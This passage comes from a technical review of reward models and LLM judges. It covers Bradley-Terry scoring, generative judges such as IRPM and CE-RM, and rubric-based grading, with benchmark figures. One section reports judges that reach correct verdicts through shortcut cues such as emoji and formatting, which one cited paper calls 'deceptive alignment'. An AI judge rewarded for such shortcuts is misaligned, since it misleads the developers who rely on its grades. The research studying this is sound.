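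The proof assumes that people always order the outputs correctly. If they make more mistakes on close pairs, as Bradley-Terry assumes, then repeated comparisons reveal the gaps between outputs. The case for grades must then depend on the claim that these gaps measure how reliably people choose rather than how much the difference matters.

The theorem also covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Asking labelers which of two improvements matters more would reveal relative magnitudes without numerical grades. Labelers can also compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that these comparisons produced better reward models than same-prompt comparisons, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) explains that this works if people judge all responses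 by a single reward that is comparable across prompts. The theorem is therefore an argument for collecting information that links prompts, and grades are only one way to get it.

The willingness-to-pay remedy also assumes that the value of improvements adds up across prompts, and that a dollar is worth the same however much the labeler has already spent. The first assumption fails for a developer who would cancel a release after one dangerous answer, because a second dangerous answer would make no further difference.

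Both the theorem and the remedy concern a single developer's preference. With many users, a developer must also weigh users against one another, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that populations with very different welfare can produce identical comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the resulting loss as distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy. A distortion of 2 means the policy achieves half the best possible average utility.

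### When prompts compete

Best-of-N selection involves no trade-offs between prompts, so the theorem gives no reason to collect grades for it. Reinforcement learning does involve such trade-offs, but standard GRPO gives the same total weight to every prompt whose scores vary. Grading a medical correction as worth 500 times as much as a matter of style therefore has no effect on the balance between the two prompts, unless the developer drops the division by the standard deviation or weights the prompts otherwise.

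Filtering a pool of responses to different prompts requires scores whose level is comparable across prompts, as well as the right gaps between responses to the same prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested how much learning the level helps. The researchers trained reward models on human ratings from 0 to 4 and had each model keep the top 30% of responses across all prompts. One version learned both the average rating for each prompt and the gaps between its responses. Another learned only the gaps, much as a model trained on willingness to pay would.

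With a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer, the responses that the full version kept had an average human rating 0.118 points higher than those the gap-only version kept. The gap-only version was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt, with 76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%. The full version's rating advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the average ratings among prompts, so the model was using the actual levels.

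They repeated the test on pairs from HelpSteer2, where average ratings hardly differ between prompts. The full version's selections scored 0.060 points higher than the gap-only version's and 0.180 higher than a Bradley-Terry model's. Learning the gaps from ratings therefore accounted for about two thirds of the improvement over Bradley-Terry, and learning the levels for the rest. It is less clear that better selection leads to better policies. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski detected no difference between models fine-tuned on data filtered with raw scores and models fine-tuned on data filtered after subtracting each prompt's average score.

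## Deriving single-output scores from comparison data

Good human ratings are expensive to collect, while public preference datasets already contain tens of thousands of comparisons. Some researchers therefore try to derive grades from comparisons. They have a model score the preferred and rejected outputs in separate runs, and reward it when the preferred output gets the higher score. After training, the model can grade a single output without another to compare it with.

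A scalar Bradley-Terry model already derives single-output scores from comparison data. Its main weakness as a grader is that adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences between outputs for that prompt. The most direct remedy is to compare outputs for different prompts.

### Comparisons across prompts

In the earlier example of a proof and a greeting, adding 10 to both proof scores and subtracting 3 from both greeting scores left the loss unchanged. Suppose a labeler also compares the weaker proof with the better greeting and prefers the greeting. The shift turns the greeting's 0.5-point lead into a 12.5-point deficit and raises the loss on this comparison from 0.47 to 12.5, so the original scores now have the lower total loss. If such comparisons connect all the prompts, the only shift that leaves the loss unchanged is adding the same constant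 to every score in the dataset.

The earlier finding that cross-prompt comparisons produce better reward models comes from *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, a 2024 study by Sun, Shen and Ton. They generated responses with three language models and a fine-tuned version of each, using prompts from two Anthropic datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models labeled 40,000 pairs in place of people, making more mistakes on pairs close in quality. Each newly trained reward model then picked the best of 500 responses to a prompt.

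Cross-prompt pairs probably led to better picks because their labels were more accurate, not because the scores shared a scale. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than two responses from one model to the same prompt, so they are easier to order. In a worked example by Sun and colleagues, labelers order 67.5% of pairs correctly, and doubling the spread in quality raises this to 77.8%. They also scored ten responses per prompt and built two artificial datasets. When each pair consisted of the two middle responses, same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt comparisons helped a great deal. Cross-prompt comparisons were much less necessary in the other dataset, which paired the best response with the worst.

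The test couldn't have detected a common scale across prompts, because picking the best response to a prompt requires only the right order within that prompt. The simulated labelers also applied one reward function to every prompt, but people may find it much harder to say whether a proof for one prompt is better than a greeting for another.

Sun and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier to predict from a single response whether it had won its comparison, and used the predicted log odds as the score. The classifier led to better picks than a Bradley-Terry model only when at least about 10% of the labels were wrong. Its scores do have an absolute level, but that level indicates little about quality when each comparison is between responses to the same prompt. Every pair contributes one winner and one loser, so the average target for each prompt is 50%, whether both responses are excellent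 or both are terrible.

### Teaching a model to write its scores

Generative reward models need a different training method because they sample a score as text, and the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss can't pass back through a sampled token such as "7". Researchers use reinforcement learning instead. The reward model writes several judgments, each judgment earns a reward if its scores agree with the human preference, and GRPO makes the rewarded judgments more likely. GRPO here trains the reward model instead of the model that writes answers, so each group consists of judgments instead of answers.

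Liu, Wang and colleagues used this method in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) to train DeepSeek-GRM, a judge with 27 billion parameters. For each prompt, the judge writes principles for evaluation, then critiques the responses, and finally gives each one a whole-number score from 1 to 10. An early experiment suggested that the principles matter. Gemma 2, the judge's base model, picked the better response in 59.1% of a set of hard chat comparisons. Writing its own principles raised this to 64.0%. Using principles from GPT-4o, filtered to keep those that had led to correct verdicts, raised it to 68.0%.

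Training begins with fine-tuning on sampled judgments. The researchers discarded judgments that favored the wrong response, along with prompts that the model judged correctly every time. Reinforcement learning follows, with a simple rule:

reward = 1 if the best response gets the highest score, with no tie for first place; otherwise −1

Some of DeepSeek-GRM's training examples contain a single response with a known correct score, and the model gets a reward of 1 only if it gives exactly that score. These examples can teach it absolute scores, so it doesn't learn from comparisons alone. When it gets several responses, it reads them together, so one response's score can depend on the others. For this reason, researchers disagree on how to classify it. Song and colleagues list it as pairwise, while Hu, He and colleagues list it as pointwise.

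DeepSeek-GRM writes new principles on every run, so repeated runs can give different scores. Liu and colleagues add the scores from all the runs. With 32 runs, a response's total can be any of 289 values, from 32 to 320, instead of 10. They also trained a second model to recognize unreliable judgments and discard half of the runs. Average accuracy on their benchmarks was 67.9% with one sampled run, 71.0% with 32 runs, and 72.8% with 32 runs and the second model.

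The larger range breaks ties, but the extra values help only where the runs make different mistakes. If the judge overlooks an invented source every time, adding 32 scores won't reveal it. A Bradley-Terry model trained on compatible data from the same base model was less accurate overall, at 68.6%, but on problems with checkable answers it scored 66.7%, against 63.2% for the best version of DeepSeek-GRM.

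### Comparing two groups of scores

IRPM, or intergroup relative preference modeling, keeps the two responses apart. The judge reads one response, writes a critique and gives a score from 0 to 10. It does this G times for the preferred response and G times for the rejected one. If the preferred response gets scores c₁ to c_G and the rejected one r₁ to r_G, the Bradley-Terry probability becomes an average over all G² pairings:

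P(preferred response wins) = average of σ(cᵢ − rⱼ)

Here σ is the same logistic curve as before. Song and colleagues turn this average into a reward for each individual judgment by comparing its score with all the scores in the other group. They tested several versions. The soft version uses the average of σ(cᵢ − rⱼ) as it stands. A simpler version counts the share of pairings in the right order. The version that worked best compares each score with the mean of the other group:

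reward for cᵢ = 1 if cᵢ > mean of r + δ, otherwise −1

reward for rⱼ = 1 if rⱼ < mean of c − δ, otherwise −1

The margin δ is 0 if labelers called the preferred response "better" and 1 if they called it "much better".

Suppose G = 3 and the judge gives the preferred response 8, 6 and 5 and the rejected response 7, 5 and 3. The means are 6.33 and 5. With a margin of 0, the rewards are:

| Response | Score | Soft version | Share in the right order | Mean rule |
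|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 8 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Preferred | 6 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Preferred | 5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −1 |
| Rejected | 7 | 0.37 | 0.33 | −1 |
| Rejected | 5 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Rejected | 3 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1 |

GRPO then computes advantages separately for each response. Under the mean rule, the judgments that gave the preferred response 8 and 6 each get an advantage of 0.58, and the one that gave it 5 gets −1.15. For the rejected response, the judgment that gave it 7 gets −1.15 and the other two each get 0.58. Training therefore makes the judge less likely to write the critique that led to the 5 when it reads the preferred response, and less likely to write the one that led to the 7 when it reads the rejected response.

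The soft version is closest to the Bradley-Terry model, but training with it collapsed, with scores drifting toward the ends of the scale. The soft version keeps increasing the reward as the gap between scores widens, even after the order is right, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in reward. Under the mean rule, once a score is past the other group's mean by the margin, moving it further away adds no reward.

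### Graded margins and fixed criteria

Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *PaTaRM*, also compare each score with the mean of the other group, but they give a larger reward when the score is on the right side of that mean by a wider margin. A score on the wrong side gets 0. One on the right side gets 1.2 if it is within two points of the mean and 1.4 if it is further away. In the example above, the preferred response's scores of 8, 6 and 5 would get 1.4, 1.2 and 0. The judge works from a set of general criteria and adds one to three of its own for each prompt and response.

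The two teams disagree about whether to reward the size of the lead. When Jian and colleagues gave a constant reward of 1.3 for any lead, their smaller, 8-billion-parameter judge collapsed late in training. They think the constant reward encouraged shortcuts that produced only tiny leads. But GRPO's normalization makes this constant rule equivalent to the mean rule with no margin, as long as both use the same groups. Song and colleagues trained successfully without a margin, so the collapse may be due as much to the data or the length of training as to the reward. The graded rule also avoids the fault of the soft version, because leads of three points and six points receive the same reward.

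Most judges that write criteria do so after reading the response, so two responses to the same prompt may be graded by different standards. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) instead has the judge write its criteria from the prompt alone and apply them to every response. They first tried this with Qwen3-Max, a large general model, without training it further. Compared with criteria written separately for each response, shared criteria raised accuracy by 0.3 points on a benchmark with two responses per prompt, 1.0 points on one with four and 1.5 points on one with six.

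They then trained a judge of only 4 billion parameters to do both stages. For each prompt, it writes four sets of criteria and uses each set to evaluate the preferred and the rejected response twice. Suppose that under one set the preferred response gets 7.5 and 6, and the rejected one gets 6.5 and 5. The preferred response scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the set of criteria earns a reward of 0.75. The evaluations that gave 7.5 and 5 each earn 1, because they are in the right order with both of the other response's scores. Those that gave 6 and 6.5 each earn 0.5, because they are in the right order with only one. A vague set of criteria that leads to erratic scores will earn less than a clear one.

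Training made the scores more consistent as well as more accurate. The variance of the scores across repeated evaluations fell from 0.62 to 0.18 with the same criteria, and from 1.42 to 0.44 with newly written criteria each time. The judge uses a scale from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. Hu and colleagues also tried steps of 0.1, but the scores were then often no longer based on evidence in the evaluation.

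### How close the scores come to direct comparison

These judges sometimes need surprisingly little data. The table compares them with two judges that compare responses directly, Reward Reasoning Model and J1 (Whitehouse et al., 2025). RM-Bench tests whether a judge detects small errors without favoring attractive style, and JudgeBench has 350 difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

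| Judge | Training examples | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | 237,000 | 86.0 | – | – |
| PaTaRM, 14B | 38,000 | 87.2 | 80.3 | – |
| IRPM, 32B | 21,000 | 87.3 | 79.6 | 74.6 |
| IRPM, 32B, average of 8 scores | 21,000 | 91.2 | 84.8 | 77.7 |
| CE-RM, 4B | 5,700 | 89.0 | 79.8 | 73.7 |
| CE-RM, 4B, average of 4 scores | 5,700 | 90.0 | 83.2 | 76.3 |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B (pairwise) | 420,000 | 91.2 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
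| J1, 32B (pairwise) | 22,000 | 93.6 | 90.3 | 71.4 |

*Accuracy in percent. B stands for billion parameters.*

The base models differ, so the table gives only a rough idea of the gap. Song and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training three kinds of judge from the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same 21,000 comparisons. Averaged over RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the Bradley-Terry model scored 71.6%, IRPM 77.1% and a pairwise judge 77.7%. The pairwise judge beat IRPM by 4.7 points on RM-Bench but trailed it by 3.5 on JudgeBench. In a test with smaller models and equal numbers of sampled judgments, the pairwise judge led by 0.9 to 1.9 points.

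J1 exists in both pairwise and pointwise formats, because its developers added pointwise objectives to its training. According to figures that Hu and colleagues collected, the 70-billion-parameter version got 72.9% on a set of checkable problems when it compared responses and 65.0% when it scored them separately. On JudgeBench, it got 60.0% in both formats. An 8-billion-parameter version did 5.4 points worse on the checkable problems when it scored responses separately, but 15.7 points better on JudgeBench. Scoring responses separately usually loses some accuracy where a direct comparison would expose an error, though the size of the loss depends on the test.

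PaTaRM compares more favorably with scalar models. Jian and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on the same data as PaTaRM. The 14-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model scored higher than PaTaRM on RewardBench (89.9% against 87.2%) but lower on RM-Bench (70.9% against 80.3%). In a best-of-8 test, 8-billion-parameter versions of both judges chose from a weak model's responses. PaTaRM's choices won 20.0% of the time against GPT-4.1 nano, compared with 14.7% for the Bradley-Terry model's choices and 14.2% for random ones. When a stronger model wrote the responses, both judges' choices won about 59.9% of the time.

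Single scores are most attractive during reinforcement learning because they require fewer judgments. For a group of eight responses, IRPM makes eight judgments, while the Reward Reasoning Model setup used by Song and colleagues needs 32 comparisons. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with several judges and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. With one IRPM score per response, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 54.0%, higher than with Reward Reasoning Model. Averaging four scores raised it to 56.6%, higher than with RM-R1, another pairwise judge. A larger policy improved from 53.3% to 65.0%, close to the 66.6% that other researchers had reached by training with the correct answers.

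Training the IRPM judge and then the policy took 129 hours, compared with 168 for RM-R1 and 59 for a Bradley-Terry model. But exam questions have right answers, so these gains don't show that the judge can tell eight competent essays apart. Hu and colleagues provide some evidence for CE-RM on open-ended work. They used it to train Qwen3-8B, whose score on a creative-writing benchmark rose from 14.4 to 49.1. With a version of the judge that had no shared criteria, the score rose to 39.9.

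### What order leaves open

The rewards in these methods depend on the order of scores, and many different scales produce the same order. In the example, the preferred response has scores of 8, 6 and 5, and the rejected one has 7, 5 and 3. Subtracting 3 from all six leaves every reward in the table unchanged. These methods therefore still have the free constant of the Bradley-Terry model, and the judge could give a good response a 5 on one prompt and an 8 on another without losing any reward.

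The spacing between scores is nearly as unconstrained. Dividing all six scores by 10 and adding 7 puts them between 7.3 and 7.8, yet the rewards under the mean rule stay the same when the margin is 0. A positive margin requires a minimum gap, as does the two-point threshold in PaTaRM, but the developers chose these numbers, and the gap has no upper limit. Suppose the judge gives one response 8, 8 and 7 and the other 5, 4 and 4. Every judgment then earns the full reward under the mean rule, so all the advantages are zero, and training on the pair gives no further information about whether the true difference is one point or four.

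The rewards discourage exact ties in most cases. DeepSeek-GRM loses its reward when two responses share the top score, and CE-RM gives no reward for a tied pairing. Training thus pushes the judge to tell responses apart. Benchmarks measure the same ability by counting how often the better response to a prompt gets the higher score, so a judge with a badly wrong scale could still score perfectly.

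The instructions and the starting model mostly determine the scale. The IRPM prompt describes each range in words. A response that scores from 6 to 8 is "mostly helpful and accurate" with minor issues, and one below 1 is useless or unsafe. In one of the published examples, a response that multiplied two quantities instead of dividing them got a 2, and working code with small portability problems got 7.5. These grades look sensible, but the model didn't learn them from the comparisons. If the starting model grades proofs more harshly than greetings, training on the order within each prompt doesn't penalize the difference.

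An experiment with wrong labels also suggests how much the starting model contributes. Jian and colleagues flipped half of the preference labels at random, so the labels no longer indicated which response was better. The Bradley-Terry model's accuracy fell to chance. PaTaRM's accuracy dropped at first and then recovered, which they attribute partly to ranking ability retained from earlier fine-tuning. This robustness is useful, but the judge can't have learned to grade from labels that carried no information.

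The researchers have partial answers. Song and colleagues regard the insensitivity to shifts as an advantage because it makes training more stable, and they claim consistent ranking only for a fixed prompt. Jian and colleagues report that PaTaRM doesn't widen its margins by pushing scores up without limit. Hu and colleagues suggest adding a small number of reliable human grades as anchors. That would address the level of the scores directly, but it would require collecting some of the ratings that the method was meant to avoid.

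### The close cases

Fine grading matters most for outputs of similar quality, but developers tend to remove comparisons between such outputs. Song and colleagues began with more than 40,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3 and kept about 21,000 after dropping very long inputs and pairs in which labelers saw at most a slight difference. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, removing the weak preferences raised average accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench from 70.7% to 72.9%. Scaling the margin to the strength of the preference added another 1.1 points.

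Their explanation is that weak preferences are often noise. This is plausible, because labelers make more mistakes on close pairs, and a reward that allows only right or wrong treats a doubtful preference as certain. The improvement shows that clear examples are better training for tests whose answers are mostly clear, but it doesn't show that the judge has learned to grade close responses.

CE-RM's filter leaves a similar gap, even though it starts by selecting hard pairs. Hu and colleagues started with 80,000 comparisons and kept about 29,000 that a small model ordered correctly no more than 60% of the time. After balancing the types of task, they kept only pairs that Qwen3-Max could order correctly in all nine pairings under at least one set of criteria. This left 5,700 pairs that were hard for the small model but not for Qwen3-Max. The filter removed pairs that Qwen3-Max also rated as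 close or ordered differently from the human label.

The ties in IRPM's scores give some idea of how well it scores close pairs. The 32-billion-parameter judge gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of benchmark pairs and in 11.3% of pairs from a set of human votes on chatbot responses. Averaging eight scores cut the ties on the human votes to 0.9%, but accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 66.1%. If the whole gain came from the broken ties, about two thirds of them were broken correctly. The averaged scores probably contain some information about close pairs, but much less than the low tie rate suggests.

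### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Rewarding a judge for the correct order doesn't check how it reached that order. In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for short advertisements for a product named Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Human experts preferred the response that named the product and kept to the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini picked the same response, but its explanation cited the emoji and clear labels and none of the experts' four reasons. The larger o3's explanation included three of the four.

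To measure this across many examples, Wang and colleagues used the written explanations that HelpSteer3's labelers gave for their preferences. They had GPT-5 break each explanation into separate reasons, and another model matched these one by one with the judge's reasons. The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. Models with similar accuracy could differ greatly, and o3-mini recovered nearly 50% fewer than o3. The researchers call the problem "deceptive alignment", but their evidence is about poor reasons, not an intention to deceive.

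Training the judge on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. The share of human reasons that it recovered fell from 25.1% to 21.1% on HelpSteer3, and from 23.9% to 16.8% on a separate set of creative writing. One-sided praise, where the judge praises one response without comparing it with the other, rose from 17.8% to 62.0% of its reasons. Checking facts takes more work than relying on a cue that usually leads to the right verdict, and the reward was the same for both.

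These judges compared two responses, so the results don't transfer directly to judges that grade only one. For instance, one-sided praise isn't a fault when a judge has nothing to compare. But the pointwise methods also base their rewards on how responses are ordered, and a bad reason may do more harm when a judge scores a response alone. A judge that favors emoji and headings can order the two advertisements correctly and then overrate every neatly formatted response it grades alone.

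Song and colleagues had two other language models check 1,000 of IRPM's critiques, and the models judged 95.9% factually correct and 86.0% relevant to the score. GPT-5 also inferred the scores from the critiques alone, with a correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the scores match the critiques, but weaker evidence that the critiques contain the reasons people would give, because the test included no human explanations. Jian and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't train PaTaRM's explanations to reflect how it reaches its scores. CE-RM's design may help somewhat because the judge sets its criteria before reading the response, although it may still adjust the score for anything the criteria miss.

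Wang and colleagues instead changed the reward. Their judge gets no reward for a wrong verdict. For a right one, the reward is larger the more closely its reasons match the human ones, especially if the matching reasons come first. The share of human reasons recovered rose to 37.2% on HelpSteer3, but only to 25.3% on creative writing. Accuracy on JudgeBench was 82.0%, compared with 75.7% for the same model trained on verdicts alone. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted them.

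This remedy requires labelers' reasons as well as their comparisons. HelpSteer3's labelers had already written theirs down, and Wang and colleagues argue that asking for reasons also makes labelers more careful. But most preference datasets record only the choice, and the researchers don't consider current models reliable enough to supply the missing reasons.

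## Splitting the grade into criteria and parts

A judge that gives only an overall score can be right for the wrong reasons, and a score such as 7 has no fixed meaning. Researchers who favor rubrics therefore propose computing the score from many small judgments that a person can check, such as whether a letter includes the order number.

### Describing each score

The smallest change keeps the single score but adds a written description of each level. Prometheus, an open judge model from 2023, read such a description along with the response and gave a score from 1 to 5. *R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a "1" or "2" is meaningless without a description, and that a score of 0.6543 could measure helpfulness, correctness, coherence or some mixture. The R3 judge accepts any rubric as input, so a developer can change the standard without retraining. It can grade a response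 from 1 to 5, pick the better of two responses, or mark a response as true or false.

Few datasets contain score descriptions, so they built their own. From more than 4 million public examples they picked a varied set of 20,000. GPT-4.1 mini wrote rubrics for the rating tasks that lacked them, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote its reasoning and a score for every example. They then dropped the examples where DeepSeek-R1's score differed from the known one, which left about 14,000. A smaller set of 4,000 also leaves out examples that a small model got right five times out of five. The first filter probably removes many borderline cases, such as responses between a 3 and a 4, which a fine-grained grader most needs to learn.

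Descriptions tell the judge what a 4 should look like, but it still has to weigh accuracy, length and tone in a single step.

### Criteria marked met or unmet

A rubric of separate criteria takes that weighing away from the judge. For each criterion, the judge only decides whether the response meets it. If z is 1 for a met criterion and 0 for an unmet one, and w is the criterion's weight, then

score = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

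Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula in a dataset called PointRubric. Every prompt has two hard criteria worth 3 points each and four soft criteria worth 1 point each. Suppose the prompt asks for a short letter requesting a refund:

| Criterion | Points | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the order number | 3 | Met | Met |
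| Has at most 100 words | 3 | Met | Unmet |
| Explains what went wrong | 1 | Met | Met |
| Names the amount | 1 | Unmet | Met |
| Is polite | 1 | Unmet | Met |
| Includes contact details | 1 | Unmet | Met |
| Score | | 0.7 | 0.7 |

GRPO would give the same reward to letter A, which is short, rude and incomplete, and letter B, which is courteous but too long. Such ties are common because six yes-or-no verdicts can form 64 patterns but only 11 different scores.

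Criterion verdicts contain more information than a preference. The verdicts on two responses are enough to compute both scores and see which is higher, but with this rubric, a preference for the first response only narrows the 4,096 possible pairs of verdict patterns to 1,806. In an example from Xie and colleagues, one criterion requires the right final answer and another requires supporting reasoning, and a preference can't show which of the two the losing response lacked.

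The extra information requires many more labels. PointRubric has 25,008, all generated by GPT-4o, for four responses to each of 1,042 prompts. In a check of 600 verdicts, a human annotator agreed with GPT-4o 90.9% of the time, with hard criteria weighted more heavily. Most disagreements were about soft criteria such as clarity and completeness. Splitting the grade therefore shows where graders disagree, but doesn't eliminate subjective judgment.

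Small models can do this marking, but their written yes-or-no answers are unreliable. On science questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's written verdicts scored 0.44 out of 1 on a measure that weights met and unmet criteria equally. A simple classifier that reads the same model's internal state scored 0.84. Xie and colleagues then used the classifier as the reward in GRPO, and the policy's rubric score, as marked by GPT-4o, rose from 0.232 to 0.643. When the reward came from an 8-billion-parameter judge's written verdicts instead, the policy's score reached 0.594 and the judging took 10.7 times as long.

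Classifiers built on larger models agreed with GPT-4o slightly more often but trained worse policies, which reached 0.588 with a 4-billion-parameter classifier and 0.506 with an 8-billion-parameter one. This is possibly because the larger classifiers gave more scores near the ends of the scale, so GRPO had smaller score differences within each group.

### Learning rubrics from preferences

*RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains two 8-billion-parameter models, a rubric writer and a judge, using preference datasets, which contain neither criteria nor verdicts. The writer sees only the prompt, and the judge marks one response at a time against the writer's rubric. Both start with a short round of fine-tuning on existing rubrics and on verdicts from GPT-5 mini. After that, the two models are trained in turns, with preferences as the only labels.

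While the judge learns, the writer stays fixed. The judge marks each of the two responses several times and, as in IRPM, a judgment earns a reward if its total falls on the correct side of the other response's average. Jiang and colleagues show why averaging helps. If the judge's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and n is the number of judgments in the average, then

P(correct order) = Φ(true gap / (s × √(1 + 1/n)))

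When the true gap equals s, a comparison is correct 76% of the time with one judgment and 83% with the average of eight.

Next, the writer is trained while the judge stays fixed. The writer produces several rubrics for each prompt, and a rubric earns a reward if the judge gives the preferred response the higher score when using it. Long or repetitive rubrics are penalized.

To avoid ties, Jiang and colleagues replace each verdict with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". A confident pass might count 0.8 and a doubtful one 0.1. They tested this on two instruction-following benchmarks, InfoBench and IFBench, where plain verdicts tied on 29% and 26% of the pairs. The probabilities helped on InfoBench, where they broke 98 of 140 ties correctly, compared with 63 for random numbers, but hardly at all on IFBench, where they broke 68 of 115 correctly, compared with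 67 for random numbers.

Accuracy averaged 73.1% across all benchmarks, up from 69.3% before reinforcement learning. Rubric-RM, an earlier judge that uses rubrics to compare responses in pairs, reached 70.1%. Used as the reward for GRPO, RUBRIC-ARROW raised a policy's average score from 56.1 to 65.4. The judge without reinforcement learning raised it to 63.6, and Skywork, a scalar reward model, raised it to 63.0.

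These rewards still depend only on the order of the scores, so a judge that marks two criteria wrongly earns the full reward if the errors cancel. They also don't fix the level of the scores, because a rubric writer loses no reward by setting easier criteria for greetings than for proofs. A score of 0.7 means that the response met 70% of the weighted requirements, but a proof and a greeting that both score 0.7 are equally good only if their rubrics are equally demanding.

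### Confidence behind a yes or no

A language model chooses between "Yes" and "No" by giving each word a probability. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured what a system loses by keeping only the likelier word. They compared yes/no verdicts with a continuous score for each criterion:

D = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

They averaged each kind of score over the criteria and checked whether responses that met more criteria, according to PointRubric's labels, had higher averages.

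| Judge | Scores | Whole group in order | Pairs in order | Best response picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Yes/no | 31.4 | 74.1 | 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Continuous | 75.3 | 93.5 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Yes/no | 62.8 | 91.0 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Continuous | 84.9 | 96.9 | 96.2 |

*Percent correct, with four responses per prompt.*

The first column of results penalizes yes/no verdicts the most, because one tie between unequal responses makes the whole group wrong. With the larger judge, yes/no verdicts picked the best response almost as often as continuous scores. Using yes/no verdicts therefore does less harm in best-of-N selection with a good judge than in GRPO, which uses the score of every response. These groups are also fairly easy, since each contains one response written to get full marks and one written to do badly. On a harder set, with 16 criteria and six responses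 per prompt, the larger judge ordered 37.0% of groups correctly with continuous scores and 17.2% with yes/no verdicts.

Continuous scores can distort a rubric's weights. Suppose a judge's scores on one criterion average +10 for responses that meet it and −10 for those that don't, while on another criterion they average +2 and −2. The difference between the two averages, called the gain, is 20 for the first criterion and 4 for the second, so the first counts five times as much even though their weights are equal. The second would count for less even if the rubric's author gave it triple weight. With Mistral-7B, the gains averaged 22 and had a standard deviation of about 9.

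The obvious remedy, dividing each criterion's scores by its gain, made the ranking worse when Fan and colleagues tried it. The share of groups in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though they used the true labels to calculate the gains. Division also changes the size of the judge's errors. If both criteria in the example have errors of about 2 points, these become 0.1 on the first and 0.5 on the second. The unequal gains had reduced the influence of criteria that the judge couldn't assess well.

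Limiting extreme scores helped. For each group of responses, the method sorts all the criterion scores into a low cluster and a high one, then moves any score more extreme than its cluster's median to that median. This clipping prevents any single criterion from dominating the total. The share of groups ranked in the right order rose to 77.2% with Mistral-7B and 85.4% with Qwen3.6-27B. The gain with Qwen was small, and on a separate test split clipping did slightly worse than raw scores with that judge (81.0% against 81.6%). Clipping helped more when the scores were used for training. A policy that scored 43.3 on a writing benchmark reached 45.8 with raw scores as the reward and 52.2 with clipped ones, averaged over three runs.

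### Hard and easy criteria

Criteria also differ in how much they reveal about a response. Exam designers study the same question with item response theory, which gives each exam question a difficulty and a discrimination. Difficulty is the ability at which half of the candidates answer correctly, and discrimination is how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat criteria as the questions and responses as the candidates. For a response of quality q and a criterion with difficulty b and discrimination a,

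P(criterion met) = Φ(a × (q − b))

Their reward is the quality that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts, assuming that quality follows a bell curve around zero. This can separate responses that earn the same number of points. Suppose a rubric has two criteria worth one point each, with difficulties of 0 and 2 and a discrimination of 1. An average response meets the easy one half the time and the hard one about 2% of the time. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, a response that meets only the hard criterion gets a reward of 0.62, and one that meets only the easy criterion gets 0.43.

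Yazdani and colleagues also prove that no fixed set of points is best at every level of quality once criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination. "Best" here means the highest signal-to-noise ratio: the square of how fast the expected total rises with quality, divided by the total's variance. If P is the chance of meeting the criterion and φ is the height of the normal curve, the ideal weight is proportional to

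a × φ(a × (q − b)) / (P × (1 − P))

In the example, the hard criterion should count about 1.5 times as much as the easy one when responses have a quality near 0, and the reverse is true near a quality of 2. Equal points are ideal only at a quality of 1. The weights differ because surprising verdicts provide the most evidence, such as when a weak response meets a hard criterion or a strong one fails an easy criterion. The ideal weights therefore change as a policy improves.

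Ideal weights in this sense measure how much evidence each criterion gives about a response's quality, rather than how important the criterion is. If every response avoids dangerous advice, that criterion does little to tell them apart, but a developer would still want it to count heavily. The proof also assumes that a single underlying quality makes every criterion more likely to be met, which may not hold for a rubric that rewards both brevity and completeness.

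A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the criterion's text, and it keeps learning as the policy trains. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, the method increased the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points over ordinary points, averaged over four datasets. The share rose by 0.1 percentage points with Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 0.2 with Qwen3.5-2B. Each result comes from a single training run.

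Another test gives a reason to doubt that the new order is much better than the old one. Yazdani and colleagues hid the verdicts on one criterion and used the remaining verdicts to predict which responses had met it. When one response had met the criterion and another hadn't, the item response model ranked the two correctly 65.8% of the time, the same as a plain average of the remaining verdicts.

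The method's clearer benefit is that it saves work. In the groups studied, between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every response. When the method chose the most informative half of the criteria to judge, the policy's final score was within 0.1 points of the score of a policy trained with ordinary points on the full rubric.

### Real differences and judge noise

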